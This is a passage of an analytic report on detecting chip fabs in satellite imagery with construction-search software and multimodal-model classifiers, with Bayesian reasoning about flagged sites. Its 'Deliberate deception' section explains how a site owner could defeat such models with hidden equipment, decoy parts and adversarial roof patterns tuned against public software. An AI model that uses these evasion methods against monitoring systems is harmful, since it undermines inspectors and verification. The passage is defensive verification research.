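The software next finds each pixel's highest score over the period, keeps the pixels whose highest score exceeds 0.375, and draws outlines around them. It removes any outline smaller than 7,200 m² or larger than 8 km². For each year, it averages the scores inside each remaining outline and discards the year if the average is below 0.3. The remaining years set the site's provisional start and end dates.

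Take a hypothetical site of 120,000 m² where all the pixels in a given year have the same score:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Kept as construction? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The site becomes a candidate because its highest score, 0.60, is above 0.375 and the area is within the limits. Its provisional dates run from 2018 to 2020. If the score had peaked at 0.35, the software would not have drawn an outline, even though 0.35 is enough to keep a year once the outline exists.

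The second pass covers only the candidates, at 2 m resolution. It uses all the available WorldView images and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image from each month. The network now gives separate scores for site preparation, active construction and construction in general. The software multiplies the last two scores to draw tighter outlines, and may split one candidate into several sites. It rejects any site whose highest score for construction in general is below 0.3, or that has no observation of either site preparation or active construction. The first observation of site preparation becomes the start date, and the last observation of active construction becomes the end date.

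These settings suit a search for construction, but they discard much of the detail that would identify a fab. A slab that is open to the sky for 60 days is visible for only about a sixth of the year, so it would normally have no effect on a yearly median. The second pass could detect it, but each 1 m column would cover only a quarter of a 2 m pixel, so the columns would appear as a faint texture at best. Some of the original WorldView images have pixels of 0.5 m or less before GeoWATCH downsamples them to 2 m, so an analyst should check promising candidates in the originals.

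The upper size limit of 8 km² could also exclude some fabs. Nearly any single campus would fit within it, but Terafab would not if KTRH's figure of 9.3 km² is its area on the ground. In a new industrial district, the software might merge several neighbouring sites into one outline and then delete it for being too large.

A search for construction can't find a fab that opened before the earliest images, or one that a company installed in an existing building. Yandong's 300 mm line, which went into empty space in an older fab, would have been almost invisible to such a search.

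### How well the search works

Scores on the withheld regions are the most useful, because the contractors couldn't tune their software to those regions. A plot by Crall and colleagues shows GeoWATCH's F1 scores there improving over 18 months, but doesn't give the numerical values. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) says the team exceeded its targets for the programme's second phase, but gives neither the targets nor the results. The programme's testers published their own evaluation in 2025, which would be useful to anyone planning to rely on this software.

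Kitware has published detailed scores for an earlier form of the system on 17 labelled regions. These seem to be the regions open to contractors for training, so the scores may overstate the model's performance. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) reports an average F1 of 43.1 per cent for the best version, which used only free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images and information derived from them. Kitware had improved that version over many rounds of training. A version trained from scratch on the same inputs reached 36.0 per cent, and one without the derived information reached 30.5 per cent.

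An F1 of 43.1 per cent could mean that precision and recall were both about 43 per cent, or that the software found 80 per cent of the sites but only 30 per cent of its alarms were real. The F1 score doesn't distinguish between these cases, although an analyst who will check every alarm would much prefer the second.

The results ranged from 0 per cent in Peru to 71.0 per cent in Bahrain, and from 7.6 to 58.7 per cent across the five American regions alone. Any estimate of how many fabs a search would miss therefore has to be based on results from similar regions, because a national average could be badly wrong.

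Two other measures show how much the choice of metric matters. The best version had an average AUC of 98.0 per cent. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example of construction than to a randomly chosen example of anything else. It can be very high even when most alarms are false, because nearly all land has no construction. False alarms covered an average of 2.5 per cent of the ground without construction, which in a region of 1,000 km² would be up to 25 km² of outlines to check and dismiss.

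BlackSky makes the boldest claim about scale. SatNews reported in February 2024 that the company was analysing more than 30 million km² every month for US government search programmes. That is about 6 per cent of the Earth's surface, or 20 per cent of its land, though the company described it as more than 20 per cent of the surface. BlackSky also said that its software had detected and classified changes at more than 120,000 sites "with a high degree of accuracy", but gave no figure for accuracy. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's construction model and shows successful examples from Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, but does not report precision, recall or F1.

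The number of candidate sites is now a bigger obstacle than the area software can cover. SMART's larger set has roughly one construction site for every 6.4 km². At that density, a territory of 100,000 km² would have more than 15,000 sites over several years, while VerWey counted only about 635 new fabs worldwide in three decades. Most places are less busy than the regions SMART chose, but the second step still has to reject nearly everything the first one finds.

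### One label for factories and warehouses

SMART's building-type labels are too broad to help much with that second step. The "industrial" label covers factories, power plants, warehouses, distribution centres and ports, so even a model that learned it perfectly would put a fab and a warehouse in the same class.

In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) count 7,886 industrial observations in the SMART dataset, where only about a quarter of all observations have a building-type label. They have turned the dataset's labels into questions and answers for training a model to describe construction sites in words, and hope for answers such as "this completed building is likely a data center". But SMART has no separate label for data centres, so it couldn't be used to check that answer.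 The work does not yet include any test results.

The industrial sites could still be useful if someone relabelled them. They already have outlines and dates, so an annotator would only need to look up what each one became. This would produce a large set of warehouses and ordinary factories under construction, the sites a fab classifier would most often have to reject.

### Earlier facility classifiers

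Researchers began classifying buildings by function well before SMART. Functional Map of the World, a public dataset from 2018, pairs high-resolution satellite images with the uses of the buildings in them, and its makers ran a contest. Pritt and Chern (2020) entered a group of neural networks that combined the image with information about how the satellite took it, and they were in second place when they wrote *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning*.

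Other researchers searched directly for one kind of site. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a detector for fracking wells that had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.85 in a blind test in North Dakota. The detector also searched all 119,000 km² of Pennsylvania in two hours on a single graphics card and returned 3,200 detections.

That score is much better than WATCH's, but the task is easier. A well site is small, fairly standard and almost entirely outdoors. A search for wells also finds and identifies its target in a single step, which works only if the target looks different from everything else at the resolution of the search.

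### How APERTURE recognises a facility

The most relevant recent method starts from a list of visible parts, much like the key for uranium mills. In *APERTURE*, Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026) describe what each kind of facility should contain and ask a multimodal model (a language model that also takes images as input) whether those things are visible. They don't train the model on labelled satellite images.

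A language model first describes what each part looks like, what people might mistake it for and where it should stand. A power station's chimney, for instance, is a bright circle 15 to 30 m across with a very long, thin shadow, and it should stand beside the boiler house. A cooling tower is much wider and has a shorter, thicker shadow. The descriptions can differ between countries.

The multimodal model then looks at an image tile about 2 km across and answers yes or no to the question of whether the part is there. The researchers take the strengths that the model internally assigns to "yes" and "no", z₁ and z₀, and convert them into a score between 0 and 1:

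p(yes) = e^(z₁/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + e^(z₀/τ))

The constant τ, set to 30, keeps the scores from clustering at 0 and 1. Using the model's stated confidence instead of these scores was nearly useless with Gemma 4, an open model from Google. It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 98.7 per cent of 35,200 answers, and the average was 0.934 when it marked a part as present and 0.933 when it marked one as absent.

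Small parts are hard to see in the full tile, so the method also zooms in. The model chooses the quarter of the tile most likely to contain the part, then repeats this within the chosen quarter until the crop is a suitable width. Reaching the narrowest crop, about 130 m across, takes five questions, while checking every crop at every level would take 341.

The final score for a part is a weighted average:

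c = 0.75 × (score from the full tile) + 0.25 × (score from the close-up)

If a chimney scores 0.5 in the full tile and 0.9 in the close-up, c is 0.6. The score for a facility type is the unweighted average over all the parts on its list, and the method selects the type with the highest score.

Mondal and colleagues tested this on 800 sites in India, the United States and China. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

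| What the model uses | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the name of each facility type | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| Parts, full tile only | 78.6 | 92.5 |
| Parts, close-ups only | 55.1 | 74.7 |
| Parts, both views (APERTURE) | 80.2 | 95.7 |

The choice of model matters more than the method. Gemini 3.1 Pro does better when given only six names than Gemma 4 does with the full procedure, even though the Gemini results rely on stated confidence. Newer models will probably do better. This makes general models a serious option for recognising fabs, since they can be used without first collecting thousands of labelled fab images.

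The six types are steelworks, liquefied natural gas terminals, nuclear power stations, oil refineries, coal and other thermal power stations, and sewage works. None is a fab, and most have large, distinctive equipment outdoors. For example, liquefied gas terminals have huge round tanks and often a jetty, and sewage works have rows of open basins. The test never requires the model to tell large, plain buildings apart by a few pipes and stacks.

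The two views are also poorly suited to recognizing fabs. The software shrinks every view to 224 pixels across, so each pixel of the full tile covers about 9 m, nearly as coarse as Sentinel-2, and that view contributes three-quarters of the final score. In the narrowest crop, a pixel covers about 0.6 m, so a 1.5 m exhaust stack is less than three pixels wide. The close-ups might show a fab's exhaust equipment, but they performed worst of the method's parts when used alone.

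### What happened when researchers erased the parts

A list of parts is a good explanation of the model's answer only if the answer depends on those parts. To check this, Mondal and colleagues digitally erased three parts, one after another, from 15 images of each facility type and measured how far the score for the correct type fell. In the table, a fall of 0.50 would lower a score from 0.95 to 0.45.

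| Facility | Sites in the main test | Fall with APERTURE | Fall with close-ups only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sewage works | 158 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Liquefied gas terminal | 49 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Oil refinery | 159 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Nuclear power station | 74 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Power station | 180 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Steelworks | 180 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

At the sewage works, erasing the sludge digester and the aeration basin lowered the APERTURE score by only 0.16. Erasing the round settling tank accounted for most of the total fall. At the power stations, even erasing the chimney, the cooling tower and the coal heap left most of the score intact.

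The steelworks' score barely fell. When the model was given only the names, its score for "steelworks" rose slightly, by 0.07. A steelworks is large and varied, so plenty of other evidence may remain after three parts are removed. The model may also recognise the general look of the place and report parts as present when they aren't visible. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and 15 images per type is a small sample.

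When a model reports that a site is a fab because it has scrubbers, a gas column and chemical stores, those may be its actual reasons, or it may have relied on something else, such as the large roof or the neighbourhood. An analyst can easily test whether the scrubbers mattered by erasing them from the image and running the model again. If the score stays the same, the scrubbers weren't the reason.

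### Adding fabs to the list

An analyst could add fabs to APERTURE today. The earlier tables of fab equipment already contain most of the details needed for the descriptions, including size, position and look-alikes. An entry for exhaust stacks, for example, could mention the connecting ducts and list gas turbines as a look-alike.

Mondal and colleagues tried a similar update on brick kilns. They added clues for a newer, cleaner design to the existing descriptions, and the average conversion score at 100 kilns rose from 0.343 to 0.727 without retraining. All 100 had converted, so the result doesn't show how often the new wording would wrongly flag a kiln that had not.

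The plain average would cause trouble with fabs. Suppose the fab list has eight parts: a large blank block, roof ducts, stacks, a chemical store, a gas column, gas tanks, cooling towers and a substation. At a hypothetical fab that gets its gas by pipeline and keeps its cooling and electrical equipment indoors, only the first four are visible. If each visible part scores 0.9 and each hidden one 0.1, the fab type scores

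(4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.50.

A data centre list with a large block, cooling towers, generators and a substation would score 0.30, because only the block is visible. So far the method works. Now add a display plant list with the same eight parts and a glassworks. With no glassworks in sight, it scores

(4 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 9 ≈ 0.46.

The fab type scores highest, but it would lead by the same margin at a display plant with no glassworks next door, such as BOE's plant in Beijing, so the method would label such plants as fabs. A better scoring rule would count a missing glassworks as only weak evidence, allow the answer "fab or display plant", and give stacks and ducts more weight than a substation.

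### Few examples, regional styles and old images

Training a model directly on fabs would avoid some of these problems, but VerWey's 635 fabs are a small and varied training set for a neural network. Fabs are also often near-copies of each other, so a model trained on Micron's fab at Boise and tested on the similar ones at Clay would appear more accurate than it is.

The APERTURE study gives the clearest measure of how much regional style matters. Mondal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Gemma's scores for the parts. It reached a macro-F1 of 84.5 per cent when trained and tested on different sites in the same country, but only 68.2 per cent when trained on two countries and tested on the third. The version with no training scored 80.2 per cent, so it was the better choice for a country without labelled examples.

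The countries with the most openly documented fabs may not be those an inspector most wants to search. A model trained on American campuses such as Clay might rely on gas yards as a cue, though a fab in a Chinese industrial district doesn't need them.

Old images can lead a user to miss a fab. APERTURE's images come from a public archive of world imagery, which can be out of date. An archive picture of the Clay site from before 2026 would show trees. A model given only that picture would correctly label it as having no fab, and a careless user would conclude that the site has none. A search like GeoWATCH avoids this problem because each of its images has a date. However, SMART's main labels end in August 2021, before work began on the largest fabs now under construction.

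Any classifier should report the image's date along with its answer. If a candidate comes from a search for new construction, the image used to classify it should be newer than the search's end date, or it may show an unfinished building.

### Deliberate deception

The owner of a secret fab could try to fool both the software and the human analyst. The easiest way is to hide the parts on the list, for instance by moving equipment indoors. Some ordinary fabs already do this, so this alone wouldn't look suspicious. A fab has few distinctive parts visible from above, so hiding them would probably lower its score sharply, as in the erasure test on sewage works.

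Adding false parts to a fab may be cheaper than hiding real ones. A row of parked trailers along a blank wall would suggest a warehouse, and a row of container-like boxes would suggest a data centre's generators. Neither would explain the fab's exhaust stacks, but the trailers might still outweigh the stacks in a program that averages many clues. An owner with several factories that aren't fabs could also add dummy stacks and tanks to them, so that inspectors waste visits there.

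Carefully chosen patterns can also make neural networks give a wrong answer with high confidence, even when the pattern means nothing to a person. In a laboratory, the attacker can change individual pixels of the image. A fab's owner can't edit the satellite's picture, but can paint a pattern on the roof. A roof of 200 by 400 m covers 320,000 pixels at 0.5 m resolution, which leaves ample room for a pattern. The pattern would have to work in different light, from different angles and at different resolutions, and a person who looked at the image might notice something odd.

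Public software makes it easier to disguise a fab. Kitware has released the code and trained networks for GeoWATCH, and anyone can test a picture of their own building with a commercial multimodal model. An owner could keep altering a design and testing simulated images until the score fell. Openness also lets other researchers find the software's faults, so the risk of misuse doesn't mean it should be secret. But an inspectorate would be wise to use several different models, keep at least one of them private, and have people check a random sample of the sites that the software rejects.

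These tricks are much less likely to defeat a construction search, which doesn't depend on what the building is for. The greater risk is at the second step, where a classifier might reject a site the search has found.

### A fair test for fabs

A test of fab recognition would not be very expensive, because most known fabs have public addresses and many appear in sharp archive images. The table shows a possible design.

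| Part of the test | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Fab, display plant, solar-cell factory, battery factory, drug factory, packaging plant, data centre, warehouse and "other" | These are the buildings that people confuse with fabs |
| Fabs | At least 100 in the final test, with old and new, large and small | Gives a usable estimate of recall |
| Other sites | At least 1,000, including 50 or more display plants if that many can be found | Gives a usable estimate of false alarms |
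| Countries | China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and several in Europe and Southeast Asia | Building styles and shared services differ |
| Withheld data | Whole countries and whole companies, never other images of a training site | Companies repeat their designs |
| Images | The same satellites, seasons and resolutions for every class, at 0.5 m and again at 10 m | Stops the model from using the type of image as a clue |
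| Stages | Open structure, closed but unfinished, and working | Different evidence is visible at each stage |
| Results | The full table of right and wrong answers, as counts, for each country | An average can hide a failure on fabs |

The number of fabs in the test set matters because small tests give imprecise estimates. If a model finds 24 of 30 fabs, its measured recall is 80 per cent, but the true value could plausibly be from 61 to 92 per cent. If it finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71 to 87 per cent. If a model raises no false alarms on N non-fab sites, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 3/N, so a clean result on 1,000 sites would rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent.

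The non-fab sites should come from the same districts as the fabs where possible. CXMT's fab and BOE's display plant in Beijing are an ideal pair. If all the fabs came from science parks and all the warehouses from motorway junctions, a model could score well by recognising the surroundings. Harner and colleagues' radar test of well pads had a similar fault.

Raw counts matter more than macro-F1, which is an average across classes, so a weak result for fabs lowers it less with nine classes than with two. A model with an F1 of 0.50 on fabs and 0.95 on each of the other eight classes would have a macro-F1 of 0.90.

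The test should also include a set of fabs with little visible equipment, such as those that buy their gas and keep their generators indoors, and a set of images edited to remove stacks or add dummy trailers. Experienced analysts should classify a sample of the same images without knowing the answers, because nobody has published their success rate either. If analysts also confuse fabs with display plants half the time, the images don't show enough to tell the two apart, and a better model won't help much.

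A separate test should cover the whole process. The software would get several regions of perhaps 10,000 km² each, some with new fabs and some without, and no addresses. If the search finds 80 per cent of the fabs and the classifier then recognises 80 per cent of those, the combined recall is only

0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

The final list would omit more than a third of the fabs, even though each step did well in its own test. The two steps may fail at the same sites, for instance in cloudy regions, in which case the system would find somewhat more fabs than this estimate suggests. Measuring the actual share would require testing both steps together.

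## Reaching a judgement and estimating its error

Fabs are so rare among new industrial sites that even a very good classifier would raise mostly false alarms. To judge whether a flagged site is a fab, an analyst has to combine that low base rate with evidence from a closer look at the site, then estimate how wrong the judgement could be.

### How rarity affects an alarm

Suppose a search finds 5,000 new industrial sites, of which 5 are fabs. A classifier checks them with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, meaning that it flags 2 of every 100 sites that aren't fabs. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a classifier can do this well on fabs. On average it would raise

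5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true alarms and 4,995 × 0.02 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only about 4.5 per cent of the alarms are fabs. Raising recall to 100 per cent would increase that share to 4.8 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would increase it to 32 per cent. For half the alarms to be fabs, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 1,050. Showing that a classifier achieves this rate would require testing it on roughly 3,200 non-fab sites without a single false alarm.

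Five new fabs is a high estimate for one region. SEMI (2025) expected construction of 18 fabs to start worldwide that year, with four each in the Americas and Japan, three in China, three in Europe and the Middle East combined, two in Taiwan, and one each in South Korea and Southeast Asia. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports a SEMI executive's count of nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030, or about 18 a year. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists more than 145 future facilities, but that total includes new production lines and projects that may never start production.

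The same database covers more than 1,600 facilities in all, so an analyst can quickly set aside alarms at known fabs. The remaining alarms are even less likely to be fabs. If four of the five fabs in the example are already listed, the search would raise on average 0.95 true alarms for the unlisted one and the same 100 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the remaining alarms would be the fab the analyst is looking for.

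### Likelihood ratios for one alarm

A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should change the odds. It is the probability of the observation if the site is a fab, divided by its probability if the site is something else. The rule for using it is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

In the example, the odds before the classifier runs are 5 to 4,995, or about 0.001. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, which raises the odds to about 0.048. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, again about 4.5 per cent. The probability is still low after such strong evidence because the starting odds were very low.

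The analyst now buys a sharp image of one flagged site and finds an archived image of its construction. How strongly the features in these images are evidence for a fab depends on what the false alarms are. Suppose they are 45 warehouses, 20 data centres, 10 solar-cell factories, 5 display plants and 20 other factories. The table shows how many of these sites, and of the true alarms (rounded to 5), remain as the analyst looks for three features in turn. Each column counts only the sites that also have the features in the columns before it.

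| Kind of site | Alarms | Scrubbers with ducts and stacks | Gas tanks | Dense column grid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fab | 5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| Display plant | 5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| Solar-cell factory | 10 | 9 | 7.2 | 1.44 |
| Other factory | 20 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Data centre | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 24 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Share that are fabs | 4.8% | 19% | 22% | 40% |

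The rates used to calculate the table are also invented. Scrubbers are visible at 90 per cent of fabs, display plants and solar factories, and at 30 per cent of other factories. Gas tanks are visible at 80 per cent of the same three kinds of plant and at 30 per cent of other factories. The column grid is visible at 90 per cent of fabs and display plants, 30 per cent of data centres, 20 per cent of solar factories and 10 per cent of other factories.

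A site with all three features has a 40 per cent chance of being a fab. An analyst who multiplied the three likelihood ratios as if the features were unrelated would get a very different answer. Among all 100 false alarms, 19.5 have scrubbers, 18 have gas tanks and 14.5 have a dense column grid, so the separate ratios are

0.9 / 0.195 ≈ 4.6, 0.8 / 0.18 ≈ 4.4 and 0.9 / 0.145 ≈ 6.2.

Their product is about 127. Multiplying this by starting odds of 0.05 gives odds of 6.4, or a probability of 86 per cent, which is more than double the correct figure.

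Scrubbers and gas tanks often occur together because factories that use dangerous chemicals often need both. Seeing scrubbers rules out warehouses and data centres, and most of the remaining sites have gas tanks whether or not they are fabs. After that, the likelihood ratio for gas tanks is only about 1.2, and the ratio for the column grid falls from 6.2 to 2.3. Multiplying the ratios is correct if each one takes account of what the analyst has already seen.

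The three features do not separate display plants from fabs. Both start at 5 and fall to 3.24, because each feature is as common at one as at the other. Adding more features that are equally common at both would not help, however sharp the image. The analyst needs evidence that is much more common at one than at the other, and this usually comes from a document.

Suppose 60 per cent of fabs have a public permit that mentions wafer polishing or copper wastewater, and 1 per cent of other sites seem to have one, perhaps because the analyst matched a permit to the wrong building. Finding such a permit would raise the probability that a site is a fab from 40 to about 98 per cent. Finding no permit of any kind would leave the probability near 40 per cent if other factories' permits are as hard to find as fabs' permits.

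The probability also depends on the guess about the mix of look-alikes in the region. With 1 display plant and 14 solar factories among the false alarms, the three features would give a probability of 53 per cent. With 10 display plants and 5 solar factories, they would give 31 per cent. A range of roughly 30 to 55 per cent therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 40 per cent. Counting the region's display plants might narrow that range more than another image would.

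### Mistaken identities and successes

Nuclear researchers have published more about their mistakes than people who study chip factories have. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015), a report for the European Commission's research centre, describes three false positives.

In 2013, a self-described former CIA analyst pointed out a "mystery complex" in China on a *Wired* blog, and the story spread quickly. Stefan Geens, a blogger who knew the area and had worked with satellite images, explained that it was an ordinary new industrial park. In her guide to imagery analysis, Krawec says to establish the context before collecting any images, and here the context was enough to identify the site.

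The second false positive was a factory at Hasaka in north-east Syria. According to Lewis in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Associated Press that it was a uranium centrifuge plant, identical to one that the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had supplied to Libya. Independent analysts matched the building to online photographs of a textile factory built by East Germany. The engineer who had run the project then confirmed to a German journalist that it was a cotton-spinning plant.

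The large circular foundation of a 30-storey cylindrical hotel at Shiraz in Iran looked much like an early stage of the Arak reactor, whose round base was about 32 m across. Photographs posted online would have quickly shown that it was a hotel, and older satellite images showed an amusement park on the site in 2005. An analyst who relies on one striking feature early in construction could make the same kind of mistake with a fab, for example by mistaking the dense column grid of a multi-storey car park for that of a fab.

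Most of the successes that Pabian and Lewis describe began with a tip. Villagers in Burma told a newspaper that the government had razed their homes to build an arms factory. The government denied it and arrested the journalists. Lewis and his colleagues found the site, bought images of it, and saw a giant factory that looked just like others built by the state arms directorate. In Iran, a news report said that the head of the country's atomic energy organisation had visited a nuclear waste store near Anarak. According to Pabian, a fairly easy search of the surrounding area turned up a candidate, a 75 by 25 m structure inside an exclusion zone.

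Tips like these help by making the target less rare among the sites to be searched. If a tip cuts the search from 1,000 sites to 11, and one of those 11 is the target, the odds that any given site is the target rise from 1:999 to 1:10. An observation with a likelihood ratio of about 100 would have the same effect. But these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because Pabian and Lewis chose them as instructive examples.

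### When a missing feature is evidence

A feature's absence has a likelihood ratio too:

(1 − share of fabs where it is visible) / (1 − share of other sites where it is visible).

A missing feature is strong evidence against a fab only if the analyst would almost certainly have seen it at a real one. With the rates in the earlier example, finding no scrubbers or stacks at a flagged site gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.805, or about 0.12, which cuts the odds of a fab by a factor of eight. Finding no gas tanks gives 0.2 / 0.82, or about 0.24. But if gas tanks were visible at only 30 per cent of fabs, because the others got their gas by pipeline, the ratio would be 0.85 and finding none would barely change the odds.

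An allegation about a site in Tehran is a good test of this rule. In 2015, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, said that Iran was enriching uranium deep beneath a site called Lavizan-3. Officially, a company named Matiran used the site to produce passports and identity cards. *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (Baxter, 2015) lists what was missing from the satellite images.

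| Missing sign | How strongly it counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Digging for a large underground hall | Strongly: many images cover the years when the work supposedly took place |
| Tunnel entrances for lorries | Fairly strongly, though a building can hide an entrance |
| Snow melted by warm air from vents | Moderately: the air could leave through a building |
| Electrical substation and power lines | Moderately: Iran had disguised a substation elsewhere |
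| Vehicles in over a dozen images | Weakly: an ordinary workplace would have vehicles too |

The weights in the right-hand column are judgements based on the evidence and do not come from Baxter. Digging deserves the most weight. Lewis explains that builders normally make a large underground hall on flat ground by digging a huge pit, building inside it and covering it with earth. None of the many images from 2004 to 2008 shows such a pit, which would be much harder to hide than a finished ventilation shaft.

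The missing substation is weaker evidence than it seems, because operators can hide a site's power supply. At Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, according to Pabian, the operators buried the utility connections and enclosed the substation in a building that looked like a workshop. Iraq had earlier buried about 1.5 km of power line at its Tarmiya enrichment site.

The vehicles hardly help. Even if a lorry stood in the yard for 10 per cent of daylight hours, a set of 12 daytime images taken at random times would show no lorry 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). A working passport factory would also need deliveries, so an empty yard doesn't favour either explanation.

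Lewis writes that the imagery "did not conclusively disprove the allegations" but raised serious doubts about them. Other evidence cast more doubt on them. The group had published a photograph of a heavy vault door, supposedly from the underground plant. Analysts traced the photograph to an Iranian safe manufacturer's advertising images and identified the company warehouse where the door was probably standing. Lewis and the German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger also found a recent visitor to Lavizan-3 who confirmed that it made identity documents.

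Similar reasoning seems to have led to the wrong answer at Kangson, near Pyongyang. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) noted that the site had no visible air-conditioning units, unlike plants in North Korea and Pakistan with the same type of centrifuge. The site also seemed to lack maintenance workshops. Countries monitoring it had seen no deliveries of uranium cylinders, though a plant at full capacity would need 40 to 60 transfers a year. 38 North concluded that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts, but said that only an on-site inspection could establish its function.

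In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un at an enrichment plant. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reports that the outer wall of one room lined up well with a new extension at Kangson. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* says that a 2002 image of Kangson shows a layout and dimensions similar to those of known enrichment halls in North Korea and Pakistan, which are 93 m long inside. Beyond Parallel records that by June 2025 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency was referring to "the Kangson enrichment plant".

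The photographs and the matching dimensions make an enrichment plant the better explanation. However, Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* reports that Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, thought the photographs were probably taken somewhere else, because putting centrifuges under offices would make no sense.

The air conditioners missing at Kangson could have been indoors, or could have looked different from those at the few other plants analysts had seen. A pit at Lavizan-3 would have been in plain view, so its absence was stronger evidence. For the same reason, the lack of a dense column grid in a good run of construction images is stronger evidence against a fab than the lack of a gas yard on a finished campus.

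### Huawei's sites in Guanlan

In May 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese technology company Huawei was behind three chip industry sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. The report is a useful test because it combined satellite images with interviews and visits near the sites. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* reproduces the article's opening, and heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* attributes the images to the satellite company Planet.

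| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Large buildings went up quickly after work began in 2022 | Satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 |
| The factories share a distinctive style | Satellite images |
| Huawei runs one site and is the key player behind all three | People familiar with the matter, and visits nearby |
| Huawei's site will make 7 nm phone and AI chips | People familiar with the matter |

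The shared style suggests a common developer or designer, but not that the buildings do the same work. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), the memory-chip start-up SwaySure runs one of the other two sites, and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, runs the third. An analyst who knew that one building was a fab and assumed its neighbours were too could have been wrong about SiCarrier's.

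Who operates the plant is still disputed. *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* (Tsai and Li) reports that sources believe the plant the *Financial Times* attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that Huawei denies any connection to SwaySure or SiCarrier. More recently, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) described a reported partnership between Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government to build a memory fab in Shenzhen. That makes a link between the companies more plausible, but it doesn't establish who runs which building in Guanlan.

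Several of these articles repeat the *Financial Times* report, so counting them as separate confirmations would be the same error as multiplying the ratios for scrubbers and gas tanks. The repetition also introduced a discrepancy about the plant's status, as heise says it is already operating, while Asia Business Daily says full operation is at least a year away.

### Writing down the judgement

A written judgement should include the rival explanations, the probability of each and the evidence that would change the judgement. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence agencies, requires all three where they matter to the conclusion. It also ties seven expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability. The right-hand column applies these expressions to the illustrative site.

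| Expression | Probability | The chance that the illustrative site is a fab |
|---|---:|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 4.5%, from the classifier's alarm alone |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 19%, after the analyst sees scrubbers |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 40%, after gas tanks and the column grid |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 98%, after a permit that mentions wafer polishing |

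Confidence describes how good the evidence behind an estimate is, and is separate from the estimated probability. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50 per cent chance that a fair coin will land heads, but low confidence in a 50 per cent chance that a building seen in one hazy image is a fab. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. But its standards have never defined the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies use them inconsistently. Analysts should therefore give the reason for a confidence level along with the level itself.

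Pabian recommends a simpler scale of "suspect", "possible" and "probable", and warns that readers will take a conclusion as certain if it has none of these words. His scale is easy to use but can mislead when there are several explanations, because he allows "probable" for the best one. That explanation could have a probability of only 40 per cent if two others had 30 per cent each. Under the ODNI standards, "probable" means 55 to 80 per cent, so giving the percentage avoids confusion.

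A judgement on the illustrative site could read:

> The main building is probably a fab or a display plant (about 80 per cent). The chance that it is a fab is 30 to 55 per cent. A solar-cell factory is the main alternative to both. The evidence is a sharp image showing scrubbers and gas tanks, and an archived image showing a dense column grid. Confidence is low because no source on the ground has confirmed the estimate, which depends on a guess about how many display plants are in the region. A permit that mentions wafer polishing would make a fab almost certain, and one that mentions glass sheets would make a display plant almost certain.

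The judgement should also give the date of every image.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, word their findings about a data centre in Inner Mongolia with similar care. They examine the campus in satellite images but use Huawei's own documents about the servers to judge its purpose, and write that these documents suggest a large part of the campus is specialised for AI.

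### What to check next

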